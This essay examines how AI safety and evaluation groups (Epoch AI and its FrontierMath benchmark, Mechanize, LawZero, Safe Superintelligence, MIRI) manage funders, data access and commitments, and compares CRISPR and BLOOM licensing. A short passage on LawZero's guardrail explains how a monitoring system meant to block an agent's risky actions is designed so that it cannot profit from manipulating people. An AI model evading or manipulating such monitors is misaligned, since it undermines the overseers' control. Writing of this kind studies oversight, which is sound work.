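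The Gujarat regulator could order factories to let in an auditor they hadn't chosen. A clearinghouse would need a similar power over AI companies. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House pledging to work with an independent evaluator, but the steps in it were voluntary. If the clearinghouse couldn't compel access, a company could pay its share into the pool and still refuse to let in an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

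## Epoch AI: a commercial funder and user disclosed late

Transluce allows itself to take a developer's money as long as it discloses this to readers. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts progress in AI, took OpenAI's money to build a mathematics test for AI models, including OpenAI's own. For six weeks after Epoch published the test, the public and many of the mathematicians who had written its problems did not know that OpenAI had funded it.

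Epoch AI does not call itself a safety group. On its funding page, it describes its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and itself as neutral. But its largest donor is the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds a lot of AI safety research and has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022. Epoch also raised money and recruited staff on a forum where many people worry about AI risk. Many of its supporters treated it as a safety-focused research group, and some later felt betrayed.

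### What OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original math problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch paid contributing mathematicians about $300 to $1,000, according to the forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems, to keep the answers out of AI companies' training data. When Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, Fortune (2025) reported.

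Epoch set out the terms of the deal a month later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the set and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

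Epoch's funding page gives amounts for most large donations but not for its work with companies, so what the commercial funder paid for the benchmark is not public. One forum commenter guessed from Epoch's job adverts that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Nat Friedman, an investor, had paid for an earlier pilot.

The 50 withheld solutions were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently, but they came too late for o3. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote as if this holdout set already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician, however, wrote that the team was still developing it and could not vouch for o3's 25% score until it had tested the model. He personally believed the score was genuine.

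Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher later said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor.

### Who knew, and when

The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. In the fifth, posted on 20 December a few hours before the o3 announcement, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or that it could read the solutions.

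That came out in January, after an Epoch contractor using the name "Meemi" complained on LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). Besiroglu apologized in reply, and Epoch followed with a fuller statement.

Besiroglu explained that the contract stopped Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch acknowledged, however, that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it told only some of them. So although the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, Epoch's own carelessness or reluctance explains why it did not tell the other contributors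 about the sponsorship. He accepted that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to be open with its contributors.

### Why a contributor might refuse

Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

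Another contributor, a mathematician, guessed early on that the sponsor was an AI company, probably OpenAI. In a comment on the "debacle" post, the mathematician described drafting an email to withdraw because the project seemed to do less for safety, relative to how much it advanced AI, than their other research. They never sent it, and later thought staying had been right, mainly because of what they learned. Contributors should be able to weigh a project this way, but this one could do so only because of a lucky guess. Some contributors may also have accepted lower pay than they would have asked of OpenAI because they thought they were helping a charity.

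The worry is that a maths test could help OpenAI build better models even if the company didn't train on it. A developer that has the problems can test dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep whatever changes raise the score. If Epoch instead keeps the problems and tests each finished model once, the developer gets one score, too late to change that model.

How much this helps depends on how hard the test is. If a model solves five of 250 problems (2%) and a variant solves seven, the difference could easily be luck. At around 25%, chance typically moves the score by about 3 percentage points, so a training change that raised it to 35% would stand out. FrontierMath would therefore have been a poor guide for OpenAI's weaker models in 2024 and a much better one for their successors.

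One commenter doubted that this mattered much, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own problems with a short delay. The post's author agreed that the delay would have been short, provided the same mathematicians had been willing to work for OpenAI directly. Another commenter thought FrontierMath did more good by informing the world about AI's progress than harm by speeding it up. Both may be right about the effect, which was probably small. But a mathematician can reasonably decline to help a company even if the help would be small, and Epoch's contributors did not get the chance to decline.

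### A hidden funder, a hidden user and an unwritten limit

Epoch made three separate mistakes, and correcting one would not have corrected the others. Critics often treated them as a single failure of transparency.

Epoch hid OpenAI's funding from readers of its November paper, so they could not allow for the possibility that a company with an interest in the results had shaped the test. Naming OpenAI in the paper would have fixed that, and Epoch would have given up only whatever the secrecy was worth to OpenAI.

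The late disclosure also hid that OpenAI was a user of the benchmark. Epoch named its funder in December, but "support" could have meant a donation without access to the problems. A benchmark can also have a commercial user that didn't fund it, since a charity could pay for a benchmark that its makers later sell to a developer. A contributor who objects to helping OpenAI needs to know who will hold the problems, and the funder's name only suggests the answer.

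Finally, Epoch relied on a spoken promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Full disclosure would have revealed how weak this limit was, but would not have strengthened it. Because OpenAI owned the dataset, it could do anything with it that it had not agreed to give up, whereas a licensee may do only what the licence permits. To enforce the promise in court, Epoch would have had to prove what OpenAI had agreed to without a written document. As Besiroglu described it, the promise also covered only training, so OpenAI could have tested experimental versions of its models on the problems without breaking it.

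A contributor replied on LessWrong that a written promise would not have been very reassuring either, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing. This is a fair point about detecting a breach, but with a written promise, OpenAI's own staff would at least have known what the company had agreed to, and a whistleblower could have cited it.

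If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the hidden ones, the developer has probably trained on those solutions. But a holdout set can't detect the repeated testing that worried contributors, because a developer that uses the tests to pick better training methods ends up with a model that is better on the hidden problems too. Epoch's holdout therefore protects people who read the scores, but does little for a mathematician who didn't want to help OpenAI.

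The "debacle" post proposed that the makers of any future benchmark tell contributors who is paying, tell them who will get access to the data, and put the permitted uses in writing, including whether the developer may use the problems to check its models during development. These rules closely match the three mistakes. The third would have been the hardest to get, because the buyer would have had to give something up.

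### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish the same information proactively. It did not promise to stop working for developers, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, told a user of the funding site Manifund that Epoch planned to keep building benchmarks with OpenAI and other AI companies.

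OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch AI said so in its 2025 impact report. The holdout was stricter than before. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. Withholding the questions matters because a company that has them can pay someone to solve them.

| Problems | OpenAI can read the questions | OpenAI can read the solutions |
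|---|---|---|
| 250 of the first 300 | Yes | Yes |
| The other 50 | Yes | No |
| 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems | Yes | Yes |
| The other 20 | No | No |

The stricter holdout soon produced some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Over two attempts, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once. These were five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, one would expect the opposite pattern. With so few problems the gap means little in itself, but it counts against a large unfair advantage.

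Epoch now states next to the scores on the results page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The disclosure has improved, but the underlying arrangement remains. According to the same page, Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy may be partly to blame, since very few people were allowed to read the problems and could spot mistakes. Epoch lists a "data audit" of FrontierMath among its work with OpenAI that year.

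A developer can get a score without getting the problems, as Google DeepMind did for *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's system and collected the answers, and the system's developers did not look at either. The system solved 23 of 48. This still required trusting Google not to look, because the problems passed through its software, but Google never had a copy to test its experimental models on.

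Epoch went further with a later benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. A charity, Schmidt Sciences, paid for the pilot. The problems are public, and Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions. It promises to offer all buyers the same terms and give none exclusive access. Buyers who find a solution must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and the contributor shares the right to publish it. Contributors may still work on their own problems.

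This is a much better arrangement for contributors, who can see before they start that AI companies may buy the checker. Epoch lists OpenAI as a collaborator on it. But Epoch has not announced any limit on how buyers may use the checker, and because it marks answers automatically, a developer could also use it to reward a model during training. The danger is small while models almost never solve the problems, because they would get almost no rewards to learn from, but it grows as models improve.

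Epoch AI now commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether it can publish the work. It charges companies at least what industry consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise those companies. It holds shares in AI and chip companies as part of a wider portfolio, which Transluce does not allow itself to do.

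The wording on the funding page is weaker than the January 2025 promise in one respect, because it does not specify when Epoch will disclose an agreement or to whom. A disclosure on the day of a product launch would satisfy it. Epoch could easily fix this in the agreement that each mathematician signs, by naming the funder and everyone who will get the problems, and letting the mathematician withdraw unpublished problems if the list changes. Contributors could then enforce the promise themselves.

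### Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize, a company that aims for "the full automation of the economy". Two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded it with him. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the founders put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, which is what the world's workers earn. Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI.

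Mechanize sells "reinforcement learning environments" to leading AI developers. Each one simulates a piece of office work, such as fixing a fault in a program. A model attempts the task, software grades the result, and the developer uses the grade as a reward in training. A benchmark is very similar, except that the developer is supposed to use it after training. People learn much of how to build these environments if they spend a year getting experts to write hard tasks with answers that a computer can check.

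Some critics objected partly because they suspected that Mechanize would use datasets or tests that donors had paid Epoch to build. Barnett denied this in a forum discussion, saying that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of anything developed in his earlier roles. One critic objected that the word "meaningful" gave him a lot of leeway, but nobody produced evidence that Mechanize had taken anything.

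The criticism about knowledge and reputation is harder to answer. Donors who wanted the world to understand AI better, without speeding up its development, had paid for three people to become well-known experts on where AI was heading. Those people then used their expertise to start a company that speeds up AI development. A commenter compared them to a lawyer who trains for years at an environmental charity and then takes a well-paid job with a timber company. Another thought the move would harm forecasting groups in general, which benefit from hiring people who disagree about AI risk. If such hires later sell what they learned, funders and colleagues will become less willing to share information with them.

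Barnett replied that a grant to a person's employer does not oblige that person to serve the donor's views for life. As far as he knew, the grants that funded his work had no conditions about slowing AI down. His defenders added that he had publicly opposed slowing AI for years, so nobody who followed his work could claim to have been misled. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders answered the broader charge that their work would destroy the world, and complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument they could respond to.

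The founders have the stronger case on the charge of betrayal, since they broke no known promise and seem to believe that automation will do a great deal of good. But the donors' disappointment was reasonable. They had assumed that Epoch's staff shared their aims, and Epoch had never had to confirm or correct that assumption in writing. Sevilla, who stayed, said he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. Epoch's outlook may have been rather different when it took donations in 2025 than when it took them in 2022.

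### Whether a promise can bind people who leave

Even if Epoch had promised in 2022 never to sell training material to frontier developers, its former staff could still have started Mechanize in 2025, because the promise would have bound only Epoch.

An employer can bind its staff through their contracts, but only to a limited extent. A confidentiality agreement can protect unpublished data and code, but not staff's knowledge of how to design a good test or published work, which was most of what Epoch produced. A ban on joining or founding certain companies would restrict staff more, but California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce almost all such bans. They would also be risky, because staff who need their employer's permission to take another job may be slower to report that it has broken its promises. Goodfire's old non-disparagement agreements show that safety companies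 do sometimes use contracts to keep staff quiet.

US law on former federal officials offers a more modest model. It permanently bars them from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, but generally lets them work in the same industry. A research group could similarly ask staff to agree that, for a year after leaving, they will not sell a product built on a project they ran. A court might not enforce even that agreement, but someone who had signed it would find it harder to claim that nobody had raised the issue with them.

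A research group has more power over people while it still employs them. It can require staff to report a planned company as soon as they start raising money or recruiting for it, and then take them off related projects and cut their access to unpublished data. Besiroglu and Erdil expected to stay at Epoch for about another month when they announced Mechanize, according to Dyos. There is no sign that they misused that month, but donors had no way to tell.

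A group could also try to hire only people who share its donors' aims. Sevilla thinks a range of views makes Epoch's forecasts more accurate, and a forecaster whose staff all fear AI would be less convincing to anyone who doesn't. One critic of Mechanize argued instead that Epoch should have avoided projects easily turned into training material, such as tests of how well a model can use a computer. Epoch was developing such a test in January 2025. When people on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI or another developer would get the data, an Epoch employee guessed that the data would stay private but said this was not a public commitment.

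Choosing projects this way has a drawback, since the tests that best show the public what AI can do are often the ones developers would most like to train on. But it is the only one of these measures that still works after everyone has left the group. Donors can help by writing their conditions into the grant. One commenter suggested that a group whose views change substantially should offer to return its unspent money, which would at least give its leaders a reason to tell donors about the change.

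## LawZero and Safe Superintelligence: research without products

Epoch ran into trouble because it had something a frontier developer wanted to buy. LawZero and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) avoid that problem for now because they have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded SSI, an investor-funded company, in June 2024. Neither organization has publicly promised to refuse any customer.

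### What LawZero has ruled out

LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions when their estimated risk is too high.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes training that would let a system learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. The system learns to treat a text as evidence that somebody claimed X, rather than that X is true. Training rewards it for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for what happens after it answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating people. LawZero's researchers argue mathematically that, under stated conditions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across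 many separate answers. They have not yet shown that the conditions hold for a system as capable as today's frontier models.

LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", but that reason doesn't commit it to turning away any buyer, use or funder. It could still charge a developer for a guardrail. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio wants to demonstrate the method and then persuade "either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for training it at full scale.

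LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, as Waters reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By January 2026 the Gates Foundation was also a backer, Fortune (2026) reported, and LawZero had appointed a board and an advisory council. It now has about 30 staff.

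In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) for LawZero. Each country is providing about half, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The full amount would be about seven times what donors gave at LawZero's launch.

That makes it hard to take the claim about government pressure literally. LawZero (2026) said it would open an office in Berlin and build "sovereign" computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister said he wanted systems that "reflect our values and protect our interests". Neither government appears to have asked for a product by a certain date, and wanting local jobs and computers is fairly harmless. But the governments have committed "up to" a sum, which usually leaves the funder some say over later payments.

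### What SSI has postponed

Safe Superintelligence describes itself as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It promises "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and says its business model insulates its work from "short-term commercial pressures".

The promise covers only the short term. SSI intends to have a product, and it has not said who may buy it or how they may use it. Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that SSI's founders had not explained how investors would earn a return or whether profits were capped.

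Nobody outside SSI has an obvious way to enforce even this much. Its investors are best placed to hold it to its statement, but they would mostly gain if it sold something sooner. SSI also plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it alone judges whether safety is ahead. It describes itself as a safety-focused research group, but it is also trying to build the most capable AI in the world.

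SSI has had no difficulty raising money. Safe Superintelligence (2025) lists a first $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Sequoia and a16z. SSI raised another $2 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. The chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026. These investments add up to $8 billion, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the total as $7 billion. Globes also reported that SSI had hired more than 50 people.

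So far SSI has kept to its plan. When other companies wanted to buy it in 2025, Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI was "focused on seeing our work through". Meta, probably one of those companies, hired SSI's chief executive instead. SSI still had no product when Nvidia invested, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). A month later, Globes reported that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. An investor said SSI would launch its first language model within days, but SSI does not appear to have done so. If it does release one, it can call the model a step towards superintelligence, and people who took "one product" literally will have no remedy.

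SSI has published almost nothing about how its research works. Nvidia will see more of that research than the public does, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers, and no public terms appear to restrict how it uses what it learns. SSI's ideas could therefore reach those developers through an investor even if SSI never sold them anything.

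### MIRI's stricter rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that was among the first to work on AI risk, adopted a much stricter limit in 2018. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Outsiders could not use the undisclosed results, commercially or otherwise, and no court was needed to enforce this as long as staff kept quiet.

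MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as "optimisation", and Soares, who led it at the time, worried that he couldn't predict what else a clear answer would make possible. It might turn out like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. That makes results more trustworthy but doesn't help anyone calculate faster, so its inventors could safely have told everyone. Or it might turn out like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares thought it could take years to find out which kind of insight MIRI had.

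Soares also thought that working in public slowed the research down, because researchers tended to avoid ideas that they knew might help somebody build dangerous AI. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would stay private, and people reported thinking more freely. The new rule let them explore an idea first and consider later whether to release it. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, since half-formed ideas rarely help anyone. Most scientists, he argued, could skip Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism and wait for Maxwell's equations. These reasons are sensible, but the evidence for faster progress came from the researchers' own impressions.

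Soares expected substantial costs. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, get useful criticism, collaborate and raise money. The early figures show no collapse:

- **Money.** The fundraiser that MIRI ran just after the announcement brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018). That passed its first target of $500,000 but fell short of its second, $1.2 million.
- **Recruitment.** MIRI had aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019. In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it reported three so far and thought six to eight most likely, though it said its recruitment efforts were increasingly paying off.

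It was too early to blame either shortfall on secrecy, and MIRI was hiring from a very small pool of people.

The loss of scrutiny probably mattered more. MIRI's leaders came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* marked a turn towards policy and public outreach. In 2018, Soares had deliberately left outreach to others. Outside critics might have found the flaws in MIRI's research sooner, or the problems may have been too hard. Outsiders can't tell because they never saw most of the work, and donors had to rely largely on MIRI's own account of its progress. One reader of the 2024 update wondered whether staff hired for technical research would have the skills for policy and outreach.

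MIRI also gave up some of its influence. Soares listed ideas it had contributed to the field, such as early statements of corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. Other researchers could take up these ideas only because MIRI had published them. Soares thought that concern about AI had spread among scientists only after its proponents made their arguments clear enough to pass on.

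### How much money there is without customers

There seems to be no reliable total for donations to AI safety research, but individual sums show the scale. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Coefficient Giving also backs Sampura Research, a new non-profit that wants to combine human and AI oversight of models. For comparison, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups founded over two years.

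| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 fundraiser | $0.9 million | 345 donors |
| Sampura Research, 2026 | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | Coefficient Giving and others |
| LawZero, at launch | Nearly $30 million | Foundations and individuals |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | Coefficient Giving |
| LawZero, 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Canada and Germany |
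| SSI, 2024–2026 | About $8 billion | Investors |
| 29 research start-ups | $23 billion | Investors |

Safe Superintelligence has raised over 250 times what donors gave LawZero at its launch. Fewer than 35% of the 29 start-ups had released anything commercial, so investors will evidently fund research without products for some years. But unlike donors, they expect to own something valuable at the end.

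The gap matters most to a group that wants to train large models. SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, which no safety donor could pay for. A small team may be better off with donors. According to NDTV Profit, Rishub Jain, who co-founded the non-profit Sampura, paid for computing for this research himself while he worked at Google DeepMind, and he expects to have more resources for it at Sampura. He first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant, and it told him to come back with a more ambitious plan.

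Philanthropy may soon have far more money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, nearly twice the total Canadian and German commitment to LawZero. Matching the $23 billion that the 29 start-ups raised would take about 58% of one year's added giving.

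The projection also assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November, as Zvi mentioned in *AI #195*. OpenAI has postponed its listing until it can make more confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Raj (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*. If OpenAI keeps to that, some of the money for outside safety research will arrive only after the company is satisfied that its models are safe.

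### Why refusing customers does not make a group independent

A group can turn away every AI company and still rely on people who got rich from AI. Stan describes outside scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Nobody seems to have published how much of the whole field's funding comes from such people, but Transluce received 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of two developers. LawZero's first donors include Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, whose founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned about the risks of AI, has pledged to give away his equity, and the gift will be worth more if the company does well.

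Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year, and 60% of it comes from donors who each give away a fixed fraction of their AI shares every year. If the group publishes a damaging report that lowers the value of those shares by 2%, it loses 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% of its income, or $120,000. That is a small loss to accept for honest reporting, and it would be even smaller if the donors owned shares in several companies. But if all AI shares fall by half, the group loses 30% of its income, and so does every similar group at the same time. Relying on AI wealth therefore threatens the field's stability more than the honesty of any one report, unless the donors resent the findings.

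The link between donations and AI share prices has some merit, since it supplies the most money when the industry is growing fastest and safety research is presumably most urgent. But a crash in share prices would reduce donations without removing the models already in use. Donors could reduce this risk by selling AI shares early or by paying for several years of research at once. Government money also helps, because Canada's contribution to LawZero doesn't rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

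SSI depends on the industry more directly. According to Globes, its investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the owner of a frontier developer also owns part of SSI. Nvidia is both an investor and a supplier, and according to Globes it would probably recover its investment through SSI's processor purchases. SSI has no customers to lose, but it would be in serious trouble if Nvidia stopped supplying chips. A promise about customers would not reduce this dependence, and a funding limit strict enough to exclude Nvidia and Alphabet would have cost SSI most of its money.

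### Whether anyone uses the methods

Staying out of the market has some advantages for a group that wants others to adopt its methods. LawZero has no sales to protect, so it can publish everything, including the weaknesses of its guardrail. Developers can try the method without negotiating a contract. If a government wants to make guardrails compulsory, it will trust advice from a non-profit more than advice from a company that sells them.

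The inventors of RLHF published their method too, but they had colleagues at OpenAI with a model to retrain and customers to supply prompts. LawZero has neither, so for now it has to learn what developers need as an outsider, whereas Apollo can learn from Watcher's customers.

LawZero's method may also be expensive. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so someone would have to train a second frontier model and run it alongside the agent. A guardrail as large as the agent could cost far more to run than a monitor like Watcher, though checking only the riskier actions might save money. Developers in close competition are unlikely to accept a large extra cost unless a law or a major customer requires the guardrail, or it also makes their models more useful. LawZero hopes it will, because it argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design.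 Canada and Germany could help by requiring such guardrails in the AI systems they buy, but they do not appear to have promised this.

SSI's influence depends on building superintelligence first. If it does, it can use its own safety methods on the system that matters most, and Sutskever may be right that products would only slow it down. If a rival gets there first, methods that SSI has kept to itself will protect nobody, and its billions will have intensified the race. SSI could reduce this risk by publishing its safety methods and keeping only its capability research private. MIRI thought the two were too closely related to separate in advance, but SSI says it treats safety as a technical problem with its own solutions, and it should be able to share some of those.

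No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses either group's methods. This is weak evidence against LawZero's approach, because the group is 18 months old and has only just obtained the money for large experiments. If those succeed, the most likely sponsor for a full-scale version is a frontier developer, since few others can afford one. LawZero would then have to decide whether to take the developer's money, whether competitors would get the guardrail on the same terms, and who could publish the guardrail's failures. It could settle those rules far more easily now, while two governments fund it and no developer is waiting for an answer.

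## The Broad Institute and responsible AI licences: limits written into contracts

LawZero could announce conditions for using its guardrail, but the announcement would bind only LawZero. To bind developers as well, a group needs to own something they need permission to use, such as a patent or a copyright.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, even if they invented it independently. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a particular text, program or picture. A licence is permission to do what the owner could otherwise forbid, and the owner can attach conditions to it. A user who breaks a condition loses the permission, and the owner can then sue for infringement and ask a court to stop the use.

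In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that a developer who gave away software for model railways could still enforce its licence conditions through copyright law. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, cite the case as support for the claim that a public copyright licence can also bind people who never clicked "I agree". An ordinary contract, such as those AI developers sign with military customers, binds only the parties to it.

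### What the Broad Institute ruled out

The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, controls many of the main patents on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing DNA at a chosen place. When farming companies asked to use the tool, Broad consulted outside experts and decided to license it with three exclusions, which it published in September 2016. Issi Rozen's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, a statement by Broad's chief business officer, gives the reasons:

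- **Gene drives.** A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit a gene, so the gene can spread through a whole wild species. This might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems. Broad bans it outright.
- **Sterile seeds.** If crops produced no fertile seed, farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Broad bans the creation of such seeds but allows work on plants that are naturally sterile.
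- **Tobacco.** Broad did not want gene editing to increase smoking. It still allows research that uses tobacco as a model plant, if the aim isn't to sell tobacco, and the use of tobacco plants to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

These conditions are much easier to apply than a ban on "harmful uses" would be, because each names an act that an outsider could recognise. Broad also made exceptions for good uses that a crude ban would block. US regulators already oversaw many of these issues, but Broad still wanted explicit terms in its licences.

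Scientific American reported that Monsanto, then one of the world's largest seed companies, was the first agricultural company to accept Broad's terms. Broad had already set conditions in medicine. Its licence to Editas Medicine ruled out editing human embryos and the cells that produce eggs and sperm, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Broad has granted more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, so its conditions evidently haven't driven buyers away.

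However, Broad and its licensees probably gave up little by agreeing to the farming bans. Nobody had commercially deployed sterile seeds in the 30 years since the idea appeared, and the UN's biodiversity convention had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. A gene drive spreads by itself, so it is hard to sell more than once. Non-profit and government laboratories are more likely to work on gene drives, but they need no written licence for internal research and so never sign the ban, although releasing a gene drive into the wild would hardly count as internal research. Monsanto's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a limit on something it badly wanted to do.

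The licences also bind only the buyers, not Broad. The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* allows bans on uses that are irresponsible in the light of "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus", and Broad decides when either has changed. It could leave the tobacco ban out of its next licence without asking anyone. A group that wants to bind itself too needs someone else to own the rights. Apollo's non-profit could have been that owner if it had kept the rights to its research instead of selling it outright. The bans will also lapse when the patents expire, generally 20 years after filing, even if Broad never changes its mind.

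### Why a rival's patents did not undo the bans

Broad did not own all the relevant patents. DuPont Pioneer, a seed company, had its own patents and exclusive farming rights to CRISPR patents and applications from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Vienna, Vilnius University and the scientist Emmanuelle Charpentier. It seems that a buyer Broad refused could go to Pioneer instead.

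But the two sets of patents overlapped, and a company that edited crops with only one licence risked a lawsuit from the other owner. Pioneer itself approached Broad for permission. In 2017 they agreed to license their patents together, and the joint licence kept all three of Broad's bans, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. In their joint announcement, they said each side could still license its own patents separately. Pioneer could therefore have given a seed company a licence without the bans, but Broad could still have sued that company for making sterile seeds.

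MilliporeSigma, another company with CRISPR patents, later made a similar arrangement with Broad for commercial research. Their joint licences exclude clinical editing of DNA that a patient's children would inherit.

When a buyer needs permission from two owners, either can block the use. Broad had such a veto, as long as its patents were valid and the buyer couldn't edit genes without them. Safety research groups rarely have one. If Goodfire refuses to help OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's own interpretability researchers can try something similar without Goodfire's permission.

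### The BLOOM licence

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) apply the same idea to AI models that anyone can download. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that these licences would complement legislation by letting developers set legally enforceable limits based on their own view of how others should use their systems.

BigScience, an open research collaboration, used such a licence in May 2022 for its language model BLOOM. BigScience (2022) wanted to share the model freely while keeping some control over its use. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, grants free use of the model but lists 13 forbidden purposes. One is "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Another is giving medical advice, which can be useful, but BigScience based some of the restrictions on the model's known limitations.

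A company that retrains BLOOM as a customer-service chatbot and sells it to a bank may charge what it likes and add its own terms. But it must include the 13 restrictions in its agreement with the bank as enforceable terms, give the bank a copy of the licence, and require the bank to comply. The same duties apply if the company offers the chatbot as an online service, because that counts as distribution. They also apply if it trains a new model to imitate BLOOM's answers, because that counts as a modified version under the licence. The restrictions don't cover BLOOM's training data or the code released with it.

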